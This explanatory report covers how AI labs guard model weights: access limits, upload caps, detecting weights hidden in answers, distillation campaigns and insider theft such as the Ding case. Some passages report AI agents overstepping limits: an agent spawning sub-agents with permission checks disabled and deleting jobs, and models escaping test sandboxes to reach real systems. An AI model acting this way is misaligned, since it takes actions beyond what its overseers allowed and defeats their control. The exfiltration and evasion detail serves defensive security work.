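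Another of Czapiński and Wolafka's calculations matters more for weights. If each service needs 14 engineers with dangerous access, 100 services need 1,400. Suppose each engineer has a 0.1% chance of causing a major outage. The chance that at least one of *n* engineers causes one is 1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ, which is less than 1.4% for 14 engineers but more than 75% for 1,400.

The same formula applies to accounts that can read weights. If each account had a 1% chance of being compromised in a year, independently of the others, a lab with 20 accounts would have an 18% chance of losing at least one. With 500 accounts, the chance would be over 99%. The 1% is only an illustration, but giving fewer people access lowers the risk whatever the true figure is.

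### The path of a weight file

During training, a model's weights occupy the memory of thousands of chips. The training program periodically saves a complete copy, called a checkpoint, so that a crash won't waste the whole run. Researchers load checkpoints to test and fine-tune them. Another program converts the final version into a form that runs faster, often by rounding the numbers, which also makes the file smaller and easier to steal. The lab then copies the result to its serving machines.

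| Stop | What has to read the weights | Who else may be able to | What would narrow access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training cluster | The training program | Anyone who can change its code or open a command line on its machines | Code review, no SSH |
| Checkpoint storage | Training, testing and conversion programs | Storage administrators, and anyone who can edit the access rules | Service identities, temporary permissions |
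| Research machines | Researchers' experimental programs | Anyone who takes over a researcher's account | An interface in place of the file |
| Conversion | The conversion program | Anyone who can alter it or find a leftover copy | Binary authorization, automatic deletion |
| Serving machines | The serving program | The machines' administrators, or an intruder who exploits the program or operating system | Startup checks, no unreviewed code on the same machine |

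Anyone who can edit the access rules can grant themselves permission to read the weights, even if they don't already have it. Google counts its identity and access systems among its most sensitive services for a similar reason. A lab should guard its own identity and access systems as strictly as it guards the weights.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, says the company's main models run on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms as well as its own service. Each of the four needs a working copy of the weights.

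### Why research is the hard part

Google's system works best when code changes slowly enough for someone to review it. A researcher at a lab may change a training script many times a day, and some experiments alter the weights or examine them directly. Google concedes that human review before deployment does not suit the iterative development of machine-learning code. It says it has "alternative controls" for this work, which are the part of its system a lab would most like to copy, but it does not describe them.

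Google runs other unreviewed code on separate machines from programs that handle user data, in case a flaw in the operating system lets one program read another's memory. To do this, it sorts programs into four classes by sensitivity. At an AI lab, the experimental programs that nobody has reviewed are often the ones that need the weights, so the lab can't simply keep unreviewed code off the machines that hold the weights.

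Google also runs untrusted code in sandboxes, which restrict what a program can reach. Sandboxing can reduce efficiency by a double-digit percentage, depending on the program. A lab's loss may be smaller, because AI chips do most of the computation and the sandbox mainly slows the ordinary processors around them. But even a 10% loss on a 10,000-chip cluster is equivalent to losing 1,000 chips. An experiment that needs the weights can also still read them from inside a sandbox, which can only limit where the experiment sends them.

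Frontier models also differ in size from Google's most sensitive services. Google can afford dedicated machines for those services because they are small, and it warns that the cost may become significant with several large, separate pools of machines. A frontier model in training or in service can occupy a large part of a lab's computing power, so the lab can't keep the weights on a small set of expensive, heavily guarded machines and run everything else normally.

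### Giving researchers less than the file

A lab can start by keeping all weights in **central storage** and having each job load them from there and delete its copy when it finishes. This gives the lab one set of access rules and one log to watch. Researchers lose some time because loading terabytes is slow, old scripts stop working, and a fault in the store can halt everyone's experiments. A job with permission to read the weights could still save a second copy elsewhere, but the lab can block writes to unapproved locations. It should not rely on software that recognises weight files by their contents, since a thief can encrypt or split the file first.

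Many researchers don't need the weights file at all if the lab gives them a **narrow interface**, a service that runs the model and returns what they ask for. Google did much the same when it replaced SSH. Teams that always ran the same few commands got a small set of fixed functions, and teams with less predictable needs got a proxy that checks each command. At a lab, the fixed functions could include generating text, running a standard test, or fine-tuning on a supplied dataset. New kinds of experiments may have to wait until someone builds a function for them. Engineers who write the low-level code that runs on the chips will probably still need direct access.

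A badly designed interface can reveal the weights. Much of a model's computation is multiplying a list of *d* numbers, **x**, by a grid of weights, **W**, to get **y** = **Wx**. Researchers who study how models work often want to record **x** and **y**. Someone who records both for *d* sufficiently different inputs can solve for **W**, apart from rounding errors. If *d* is 10,000, this takes about 10,000 tokens of text, roughly the length of a long report. The recordings are at least as large as the weights they reveal, so limiting how much data each researcher can take out would make the theft slow and conspicuous. An interface that runs any code a researcher submits protects the weights no better than the sandbox around that code does.

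When someone does need the file, the lab can require **two-party authorization**. This can cause delays, especially at night or when a long training run has failed and every idle hour is expensive. A greater danger is that colleagues approve requests without reading them. Anthropic saw a related problem with its coding tool, which asks employees to approve commands before running them. It found these reviews weak against even simple attempts to make a command look relevant, probably because nearly every command employees see is harmless. Requests for weights should be much rarer, and keeping them rare should help reviewers stay attentive. An attacker can also wait for an approval and then use the researcher's open session. The rule covers only people, so the programs that read weights all day do so without anyone's approval.

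**Confidential computing** protects weights while a machine is using them. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI*, from 2024, explains that encrypted storage is not enough because a machine has to decrypt the weights to run the model. Normally the operating system, and anyone who administers it, can then read them from memory. A processor with confidential computing shields a chosen program's memory from both and signs a statement of what code it has loaded. A separate service checks this statement before releasing the key to the weights. Some recent AI chips have a similar mode.

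The extra encryption slows data moving between chips, which matters most in training. Any change to the code also changes the signed statement, so a researcher who edits a script ten times a day needs ten approvals or an exemption. The technique therefore suits serving much better than research. It does not help if an attacker can take over the approved program through a flaw or change the list of approved code. Someone with physical access may also be able to tap the wiring, as Google fears with Titan.

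A lab will probably need to combine these measures. It should introduce central storage and narrow interfaces before two-party authorization, because approvals offer little protection when hundreds of people have a routine reason to request the weights.

### What Anthropic has published

*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic's first detailed account, accompanied the release of Claude Opus 4. It describes the ASL-3 security standard, for which the company added more than 100 controls. An employee who needs access to weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason, and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. This closely resembles Google's temporary memberships.

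Anthropic requires extra reviews of some changes in the code repositories that matter most to weight security. Engineers must sign their changes cryptographically, and the build system checks signatures using SLSA. Anthropic also uses Claude to help review routine changes, particularly to less sensitive files. This saves time, but an attacker might write a change so that the model misses a flaw a human would catch.

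The February 2026 report lists ten notable weight controls. Besides two-party approval and caps on outgoing data, they include a block on writing weights to storage outside the company's perimeter and hourly logins for privileged cloud accounts. Anthropic also rejects requests from unapproved network locations to operate on sensitive resources, so a thief can't use stolen credentials from their own machines. The list does not include confidential computing.

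One of them, "binary allowlisting", blocks unapproved software on employees' devices, whereas Google's similarly named binary authorization governs what runs in production. Anthropic's signed builds are closer to Google's control, but the company has not said whether its training and serving clusters block code that lacks a valid signature. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Anthropic has an equivalent of the control that stops a Google engineer from running a homemade program under a trusted identity.

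In 2025 Anthropic said it still had to reduce "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls. In 2026 it said ASL-3 covered neither state attackers with novel zero-day attacks nor "sophisticated insiders", which it defines to include anyone who can request temporary access to systems that process weights. Anthropic therefore does not claim to stop an OC4 operation on RAND's scale, or even every insider in OC3.

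A security blogger's review of the company's next report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), finds the same ten controls, with caveats on six of them blacked out. According to the review, Anthropic says no frontier developer can yet stop state attackers who chain together new zero-days.

The review also describes an accident on a cluster with very sensitive resources. An employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task, and old instructions led it to start other agents with their permission checks switched off. No one was monitoring these agents, so staff discovered the problem only when one agent deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic thinks that agent meant to delete only its own jobs but has no record to confirm this. It says new controls would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the checks.

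Google uses stopping a job as an example of what its Tool Proxy controls. If the cluster had accepted such commands only through a proxy that required approval, the agent could not have deleted the jobs alone, whatever its permissions. The accident did not involve theft, but it is evidence that in 2026 some programs could still act on one of Anthropic's sensitive clusters without a second person's approval or a complete log.

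According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, the company doubted in May 2026 that moving its work onto isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototype environments to measure how much such isolation would slow people down, but it has not published the measurements. It also planned to move some serving systems into isolated environments soon. Because it is starting to run more of its own hardware, Anthropic has also set new goals for the physical security of data centres and the security of the machines themselves. Most of this work is due by July 2027.

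### What OpenAI has published

OpenAI's *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI*, also from 2024, describes research clusters on Microsoft's Azure cloud, managed with Kubernetes and tied to Microsoft's login system. OpenAI has changed a good deal since then. Its later *Frontier Governance Framework*, as summarised in Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, calls for encrypting unreleased weights in storage and in transit and requiring more than one person to approve sensitive actions.

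OpenAI gave a more revealing account in August 2026, after its models had escaped the intended limits of a security test in an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company now requires stronger sandboxes for any job that runs model-written code. It has isolated riskier jobs so that breaking into one does not by itself open a route to the internet or other internal networks. It has also removed potentially vulnerable shared services and reduced accounts' permanent permissions. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) also lists weight protection and encryption but gives no details.

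OpenAI made these changes mainly to contain its own models, but most of them would also hinder a human intruder. An attacker who takes over an experimental job could reach fewer systems and would find fewer accounts with lasting privileges. OpenAI has not said how many people or programs can read its weights, so the effect on theft is hard to judge.

OpenAI's response to the incident gives an idea of how much these controls can disrupt research. Right afterward, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters for any job that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a restricted way to run code fairly quickly, then reviewed the jobs one by one. Some resumed under the new controls, and others needed further changes. OpenAI says the work brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and weeks later a significant number of jobs involving Astra,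 its most capable upcoming model, were still waiting to move to the new environments.

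## Limiting how fast weights can be copied out

An intruder who can read the weights still has to move them to a machine outside the lab. An egress limit caps how much data can leave a protected network in a given time, which slows the theft of weights because they run to terabytes. Egress limits were not among the main parts of Google's rebuild, probably because they suit little of what Google protects. Google has to send out huge amounts of mail and video, and a few stolen emails or pages of source code would fit under almost any cap.

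Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a 2024 post by Ryan Greenblatt, made an early case for using this difference. A lab might cap uploads so tightly that even an intruder in full control of the servers running the model could not get the weights out, while customers still received their answers. Greenblatt thought such a cap would be relatively simple to enforce, because it only requires measuring how much data goes out, not identifying what the data contains.

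### How much time a cap buys

Suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Copying them out takes about 27 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits a second, and about 18.5 days if the connection is capped at 10 megabits a second. If the thief first compresses the file to a quarter of its size, copying it out under the same cap takes about 4.6 days.

The extra time helps only if the lab notices the theft. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) gives the thief's chance of finishing unnoticed as (1 − *p*)ᵀ, where *p* is the lab's chance of noticing on any given day and *T* is the number of days the copying takes. The table uses an illustrative *p* of 20%.

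| Cap | Time for 2 terabytes | Chance of finishing unnoticed | Time if compressed fourfold | Chance of finishing unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 27 minutes | over 99% | 7 minutes | over 99% |
| 93 megabits a second (1 terabyte a day) | 2 days | 64% | 12 hours | 89% |
| 10 megabits a second | 18.5 days | 2% | 4.6 days | 36% |

If nobody is watching, *p* is zero and the thief always finishes. The lab also needs a way to cut the connection. If it cuts the connection after two days under the tightest cap, the thief has about 11% of the original file, or 43% of the compressed one.

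The assumption of fourfold compression may be too low. Brown and colleagues estimate that a thief willing to spend computing power on repairing the model afterwards could shrink it by a factor of 16 to 100. A factor of 16 would cut the 18.5 days to little more than one. Their main test used a small model, so the figure for a frontier model is uncertain, but a lab should not count on the copying taking weeks. They also recommend forensic watermarks, which are hidden marks in the weights that can later show whose model a thief is running. Adding watermarks takes few resources and may help prove a theft, but it doesn't prevent one.

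### Putting a cap in place

The lab first has to find every exit from the network that holds the weights. Besides the public service, these may include backups, logs sent to outside vendors, administrators' connections and test environments. A single forgotten exit lets a thief avoid the cap. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes such an exit, though no weights were involved. An outside company had misconfigured the environment for security tests, so Anthropic's models reached the internet during the tests and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

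Next, the lab should separate the weights from bulky traffic. The serving machines need the weights, but they can send short text answers to a gateway. Other machines can handle customers' files and web pages. The cap then applies to the narrow link between the serving machines and the gateway. The cap has to run on equipment that the serving machines can't reconfigure, or an intruder who controls those machines will raise it. For SL4, RAND asks for a limit built into hardware.

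The cap cannot be lower than the bandwidth needed to serve customers. Rinberg (2026), in *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, guesses that OpenAI produces about a terabyte of text a day. That averages 93 megabits a second, and a cap at this level would let a 2-terabyte file out in two days. Rinberg proposes compressing the answers before they cross the capped link. A language model can predict much of a text, so the lab only has to send corrections to the predictions. In tests on real chatbot conversations, this shrank the text to 18% of its size, or 9% with models adapted to the topic. At 9%, a terabyte of answers a day needs about 8 megabits a second, just within the tightest cap in the table.

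The lab has to leave room for peaks in traffic, however, and an intruder can use this spare capacity without disturbing anyone. An intruder who used the whole allowance would crowd out customers' answers, and the lab would soon get complaints. Rinberg's traffic figure is also rough; a commenter on the post estimated one to ten terabytes a day for each data centre. If a lab serves the model from ten sites, an intruder in all of them could take a tenth of the file from each, so the lab has to track the total across sites as well as the amount leaving each one.

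Finally, the lab needs alarms that go off well below the cap, for example when a server starts sending data to a new destination or sends more than its number of customers would explain. Someone on call at night must have the authority to disconnect the server without waiting for an executive. That decision is easier if the lab can move customers to other servers first, because staff will hesitate to shut down a whole service over what may be a false alarm.

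### Anthropic's reasons for its caps

When Anthropic announced its egress controls in May 2025, it called them preliminary and more experimental than its other new measures, many of which followed established practice. It gave three reasons for them. Building the controls had forced the company to learn how data left its systems, which had already made it better at detecting intruders. It expected to lower the limits over time until a thief would find it very hard to remove the weights before being detected, even after compromising much of the rest of its systems. The controls would also prepare the company to move weights to airgapped networks, which have no connection to outside networks, if that became necessary.

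Only the second benefit depends on how low the cap is. Anthropic does not appear to have published the cap or how long it would take to copy out its weights under it. In its February 2026 report, the company says only that the controls make copying "multi-terabyte" weights slower and easier to detect. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the cap would delay a theft by hours or weeks.

### Ways around the cap

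A lab needs a faster route for its own copies of the weights, because sending a new 2-terabyte model to another data centre at 10 megabits a second would take 18.5 days. It can restrict this route to a fixed list of destinations, encrypt the file, send the key separately and require two people to approve each transfer. But an intruder who can add a destination to the list can use the fast route too.

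A cap on network traffic also does nothing about stolen disks. Two terabytes fit on a pocket-sized drive. To protect against theft, a lab needs encrypted storage, control over who enters its data centres, and a record of every disk that leaves them.

An intruder who controls a serving machine could also hide pieces of the weights in ordinary answers by slightly changing the model's choice of words. An accomplice posing as a customer would collect the answers and extract the data. The traffic would look normal and stay within the cap.

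### Detecting weights hidden in answers

To write an answer, a model calculates how likely each possible next token is, and the server picks one using random numbers generated from a starting number called a seed. In principle, anyone with the same model, prompt and seed gets the same answer.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to check for tampering. The lab logs every prompt, answer and seed, and a separate, trusted server re-runs a random sample. Checking an answer costs less than generating it because the server can process all the tokens at once. If an intruder has changed tokens to carry hidden data, the re-run will differ from the logged answer.

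Honest versions also differ sometimes, because chips may add numbers in a different order and round them differently. An intruder can hide data in these harmless differences, so Rinberg and colleagues measured how much would fit. For a model with 30 billion parameters (individual weights), their method left an intruder less than 0.5% of the capacity they would otherwise have. They estimate that stealing a 1-terabyte model through a busy service would take more than 200 days instead of one day.

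This assumes that the intruder cannot tamper with the trusted server or the logs, cannot predict which answers the lab will check, and has no other way to send data out, such as varying the timing of the answers. A state that had reached the serving machines might well try to tamper with the logs next.

Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) tested four models in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* and found that between 41% and 87% of honest answers contained at least one mismatch, so a single mismatch is weak evidence of exfiltration. Their detector instead keeps a running score across answers, which rises when mismatches are unusually frequent in places where rounding rarely causes them. The chance that it ever raises a false alarm stays below 1%, however long it runs, provided that the prompts and the serving system stay like those used to calibrate it.

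They tested the detector on 1,000 simulated streams of 250 answers for each model and type of attack. When the intruder did not know the seed, the detector caught every attack, after a median of 6 to 14 answers depending on the model, and raised no false alarms. The 2025 rule missed all of these attacks and raised an alarm on every honest stream. That comparison is somewhat harsh, because Rinberg and colleagues had not specified how to combine suspicious tokens over time, and Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues set the rule to raise an alarm at the first token it classed as dangerous.

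An intruder who knows the seed can imitate the harmless mismatches much more closely. The detector caught the faster leaks of this kind on two of the models but missed most of the slowest ones. On the other two, which use only part of the network for each token, it missed nearly all of them. One of these two models leaked 0.03 bits per token undetected. Rinberg's terabyte a day is about 500 billion tokens, so at that rate copying out a 2-terabyte file would take nearly three years, or about nine months with fourfold compression. These estimates assume that the thief can collect every answer the service sends, but the thief would receive only the answers sent to their own accounts.

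Slow leaks therefore look like a poor way to steal a whole model while it is still valuable, unless the thief can compress it much further. They are fast enough for small secrets such as encryption keys. At the same rate, a thief could extract a 256-bit key in about 8,500 tokens, and that key might unlock a copy of the weights stored elsewhere.

Keri Warr, a researcher on both papers, works at Anthropic, which does not appear to have said whether it uses either method. Both studies used open models of at most about 32 billion parameters, so a lab would have to measure the rate of harmless mismatches on its own model and machines before relying on the published figures.

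### Learning from a model without its weights

A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities without access to the weights. In **distillation**, a developer collects many answers from a strong model and trains another model to imitate them. This is often legitimate. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) told the US Senate that the major AI companies routinely distil their own models, and that Google makes its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models this way.

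The dispute is over distillation without permission. On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA warned of large distillation campaigns by six Chinese companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to MeriTalk, the agencies said these companies had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. CyberScoop quotes the agencies as calling such campaigns "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the agencies also thought the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns.

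Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published the same month, attributes campaigns since February to seven labs based in China. Alibaba ran the largest, with more than 151 million exchanges between May and July, peaking at nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. Alibaba made Claude write out its reasoning, then trained its Qwen models on that reasoning. When Anthropic banned one group of accounts, Alibaba moved its traffic to another. These are Anthropic's own findings about a competitor, though the US agencies name Alibaba too.

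An egress limit would not stop this. If each answer averaged 1,000 tokens, the peak day came to about 6 gigabytes, less than 1% of the terabyte a day that Rinberg assumes for a large service. Labs have to rely on detecting fraudulent accounts and hiding the parts of an answer most useful for training. Anthropic shows customers a summary of its models' reasoning and, on its Fable 5 model, paraphrases some of the text written between steps of a task. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says this clearly reduced what a copycat model gained in coding and hacking, with mixed results in biology. The company calls the defences "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to bypass them.

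Distillation weakens the case for guarding the weights of a model that anyone can query. A rival that can learn much of what it wants from the model's answers has less reason to risk a break-in. Guarding the weights also does less for public safety, because Claude's safeguards do not carry over to a distilled copy. Anthropic found that such a copy can gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when few of the exchanges it was trained on concern those subjects.

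But Brown and colleagues note that a model distilled only from another model's answers typically performs significantly worse than the original. The rival also has to supply a capable model of its own and pay to train it, while someone who steals the weights gets the full model at once. Distillation also requires access to the model. Anthropic saw no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it had not opened to the public. Distillation therefore barely weakens the case for guarding the weights of a lab's strongest unreleased models.

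Preventing distillation may increase the risk of weight theft. Anthropic expects the incentive to steal weights to grow as it blocks other ways to obtain a model's abilities, so a lab that tightens its checks on customers should strengthen its protection of the weights too.

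## Guarding against insiders

A rival that cannot get what it wants from a lab's public service can try to recruit an employee. Zero-trust access and hardware keys do little against a recruited employee. The access proxy allows the request because the laptop and login are genuine and the employee needs the file for the job.

A lab can limit what each person can access, watch for unusual copying, and require a second person for the most dangerous actions. Google was doing all three to some degree by May 2022, when an engineer named Linwei Ding began copying its AI secrets, but it didn't find out for 19 months.

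### The Ding case

Google hired Ding in 2019 to write software that helps graphics processors (GPUs) run AI work efficiently in its supercomputing data centres. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), the job gave him legitimate access to confidential information about the hardware, the software and the models that ran on them.

From 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023, he uploaded files to a personal Google Cloud account. He copied material from internal documents into Apple Notes on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files, and uploaded those from Google's network. Prosecutors put the total at 1,255 documents and about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case*. The prosecutors treated 105 of the documents as trade secrets.

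These documents described the AI chips that Google designs, its machines for GPUs, a custom network card, and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer. The seven categories of secrets in the indictment do not include model weights.

Less than a month after the first upload, a young Beijing company called Rongshu offered to make Ding its chief technology officer for about $14,800 a month. He spent the winter in China, where he met investors on its behalf. By the end of May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, to develop software for running AI supercomputers. He did not tell Google about either company. He later circulated a company document stating that Zhisuan just needed to "replicate and upgrade" Google's platform.

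On 2 December 2023 Ding, who was in China again, uploaded more files to a second personal account, and this time Google noticed. On 8 December he told a Google investigator that he had wanted a record of his own work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted everything. On the same day, Ding had a colleague scan his badge at his US office to make it look as if Ding were there. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) identifies the colleague as one of Ding's former interns.

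Ding then booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January and resigned on 26 December. He had downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before resigning, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. On 29 December Google learned that he had presented Zhisuan to investors in Beijing the month before. It cut off his access, searched the record of his network activity, and found the year of uploads. The FBI searched his home the day before his flight.

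### Why Google's controls missed the copying

Ding used his own work laptop and login, so he had no need to defeat Google's checks on either.

Google also had a data loss prevention system, which monitored and logged certain transfers. Such systems typically recognise confidential files by their labels, by hidden information about who created them, or by passages that match known documents. *Google Engineer Cut-And-Pasted To Evade Security, Jury Told* (Eslinger, 2026) reports a Google security manager's testimony that Ding's cutting and pasting removed the information that identified the material as Google's. The destination probably didn't look suspicious either, since it was Google's own cloud service.

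But Google's logs had recorded the transfers, and the company eventually found them there. Either nobody had looked, or no automatic rule had flagged them. Counting the files each employee sends to personal accounts does not depend on labels and might have exposed him. It might also have missed him, since 1,255 files in just under a year averages fewer than four a day.

Google's software also compares employees' locations. If someone logs in from one place while their badge opens a door in another, it raises an "Impossible Location Signal" and alerts the security team. Ding's borrowed badge would have misled anyone who checked only the door records, but a badge scan in the United States and a login from China should have set off this alarm. Prosecutors did not say in the indictment whether it did, or how Google noticed the December upload.

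Prosecutors said Google restricted the trade secrets to employees whose jobs related to them, but Ding's lawyers told the jury that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the documents he copied, and that Google's confidentiality labels were incoherent. Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026) reports that one document marked "Confidential" was a picture of a cartoon. Both sides could be partly right, because the widely accessible documents may not have included the most sensitive ones. The jury had to decide only whether Google took reasonable measures to keep its secrets, a much lower standard than stopping a determined thief.

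By 8 December, Google had caught Ding moving files to a personal account and had logs that would have contradicted his statement. It does not seem to have searched those logs for another three weeks, during which he downloaded the stolen secrets. This was Google's most avoidable mistake. A lab can avoid it by making it a rule to search an employee's whole history after any suspicious transfer. It should run the same search whenever someone with sensitive access resigns.

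### The verdict and the sentence

In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The espionage counts required proof that he intended or knew his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions for lack of evidence but let the theft convictions stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

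Chhabria's doubts were partly about timing. Prosecutors had charged Ding with thefts that ended in April 2023, but their evidence that he wanted to work with Chinese state bodies came from that autumn. In his order, quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), Chhabria also saw no indication that any of Ding's colleagues in China had ties to the Chinese government.

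On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. Reports differ on whether he was fined $2,500 (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*) or $25,000 (Business Today, 2026, *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup*). Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

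A lab should not count on such penalties to deter anyone. Each theft count carried up to ten years in prison, but Ding got less than a year in total. The restitution is about equal to the annual salary Rongshu had offered him, before bonus and stock.

### How far the case applies to weights

Chhabria described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. This reflects badly on Google's defences, because an amateur copied documents for a year even though the company had finished most of its post-Aurora rebuild by 2022. Google caught him largely because he promoted his startup in public, which an intelligence officer would have told him not to do.

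Intelligence officers and other officials recruit employees of technology companies. In *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo*, the U.S. Department of Justice accused two Twitter employees of giving Saudi officials private information about users, including critics of the Saudi government. One of them had received payments from a Saudi official.

But the documents Ding took were very different from weights. He could open them on a laptop, whereas Google's strictest controls apply to production. If each page took up 100 kilobytes, his 14,000 pages came to 1.4 gigabytes, less than a thousandth of a 2-terabyte weight file. Even with an egress limit of 10 megabits a second, he could have sent them all out in under 20 minutes.

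The Ding case shows that Google's controls left the company's know-how open to an employee with ordinary access, and that Google could hold the evidence of a theft for more than a year without anyone noticing. It doesn't show that the controls would fail to protect weights. Terabytes of weights can't be pasted into a notes app, and to steal them from a well-defended lab, someone in Ding's position would need permission to read the file, a colleague's approval, and a fast route out of the network.

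### Know-how leaks through people

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways an attacker might obtain the techniques a lab uses to train its models. The experts they consulted rated spying through people, and other routes that involve no hacking, as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. Many leaks would not need a spy, because an employee may reveal too much in a conference talk or a chat with a friend at another company.

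In her talk *Security*, Lisa Thiergart noted that an algorithmic secret can be as small as a couple of lines of code. A researcher can memorise that without leaving a trace in any log. A rival can also hire the researcher, who will still remember the idea even if a contract forbids using it.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend compartmentalization as the main defence, dividing information so that each person knows only what their own work requires. They describe five levels of protection for know-how, parallel to RAND's levels for weights. The first two are mostly good general practice. The third adds formal rules for classifying information and a programme to detect insider threats, and they think labs can probably start on this level now. The top two may require shielded rooms, vetting to government standards, and limits on researchers' travel and communications.

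Under compartmentalization, the team that prepares training data would not learn how another team schedules the training run, so a thief who recruited one person would get only part of the method. But if the first team had already solved a problem the second was working on, nobody in the first team could point that out. Thiergart argued that the extreme separation usual in US government insider programmes would make AI companies prohibitively unproductive.

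A lab can reasonably protect its know-how less strictly than its weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a lab that protects its weights at the fourth level and its know-how at the second, because it thinks attackers are more likely to go after the weights. However, someone who steals the weights can also work out some of the know-how behind them.

### What a lab can do about its own staff

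Reducing the number of people who can read the weights helps most, because it also makes the other measures easier. A security team can review every request from 20 people but not from 1,000.

**Vetting** can catch applicants who lie about who they are. The lab can check identity documents in person, call former managers on numbers it finds itself, and confirm that the person who starts work is the one it interviewed. It isn't clear that these checks would have stopped Ding, who had worked at Google for three years before his first upload. Google barred employees from outside work that conflicted with its business, but it could not have known about Rongshu unless Ding or someone else told it. For the few people who can request the weights, a lab should repeat the checks every year or so and ask about outside jobs, money troubles, and approaches from foreign officials or competitors.

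**Monitoring of copying** should not depend on recognising a file's contents. A lab can block uploads from work laptops to personal accounts, which would have blocked the route Ding used, though he could still have photographed his screen. It can also compare how much each person copies with how much colleagues in similar jobs copy, and store the logs where the people being monitored cannot edit them.

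False alarms limit how much monitoring can achieve. Suppose a lab has 2,000 employees, one of whom is a thief. Each month, its software has a 90% chance of flagging the thief and a 1% chance of flagging each honest employee. It would flag about 20 honest employees a month, so more than 95% of the people it flags would be innocent. Investigators need a quick, discreet way to clear them, such as asking a manager whether a project explains the copying. They should not rely on the employee's explanation alone, as Google seems to have done with Ding.

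**Two-party authorization** forces a lone thief to find an accomplice or deceive a colleague. Colleagues do each other favours without asking many questions, which a thief can exploit. A former intern, for example, scanned Ding's badge for him while he was away. The second person should therefore come from outside the requester's team and should not report to the requester.

Some labs now give AI agents access similar to that of staff, and these agents need the same narrow permissions, logging and second approvals as staff do.

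### What labs have done so far

*OpenAI reportedly hires from the CIA as foreign spies target AI labs* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a November 2026 Financial Times report on how large technology companies were responding to foreign spies. According to the report, OpenAI has hired from the CIA and closes off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces". Its private and public meeting rooms are in separate areas with different access rules. An FBI veteran of nearly 24 years has run its corporate security since August 2025. At Meta, the team working on the most advanced AI has a building closed to other staff, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

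Anthropic has recruited from US intelligence agencies for "internal risk" roles, which involve watching its own staff. It told a newspaper that it vets employees strictly, controls their access, and monitors for insider risks. In a filing with the US securities regulator before its stock-market listing, it told investors that "individuals seeking employment under false identities" had already targeted it and that it expected more of them. It also warned that state-backed groups and competitors could pressure employees after they join.

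The hires suggest that the labs take the threat seriously, and the filing is good evidence that the threat exists, since companies face legal risk if they mislead investors. But Anthropic has not said how many false applicants it has caught or whether any got in. The reports on both labs also omit the details an outsider would most want to know, such as how many people can read the weights and how quickly the security team would notice unusual copying.

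OpenAI also had a case that autumn. On 30 September its staff found an audio recorder in the executive conference room of a San Francisco office. Someone had wrapped it in toilet paper and plugged it into the back of a television, probably two days earlier. The FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer on 9 October. He has pleaded not guilty, according to a November 2026 report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

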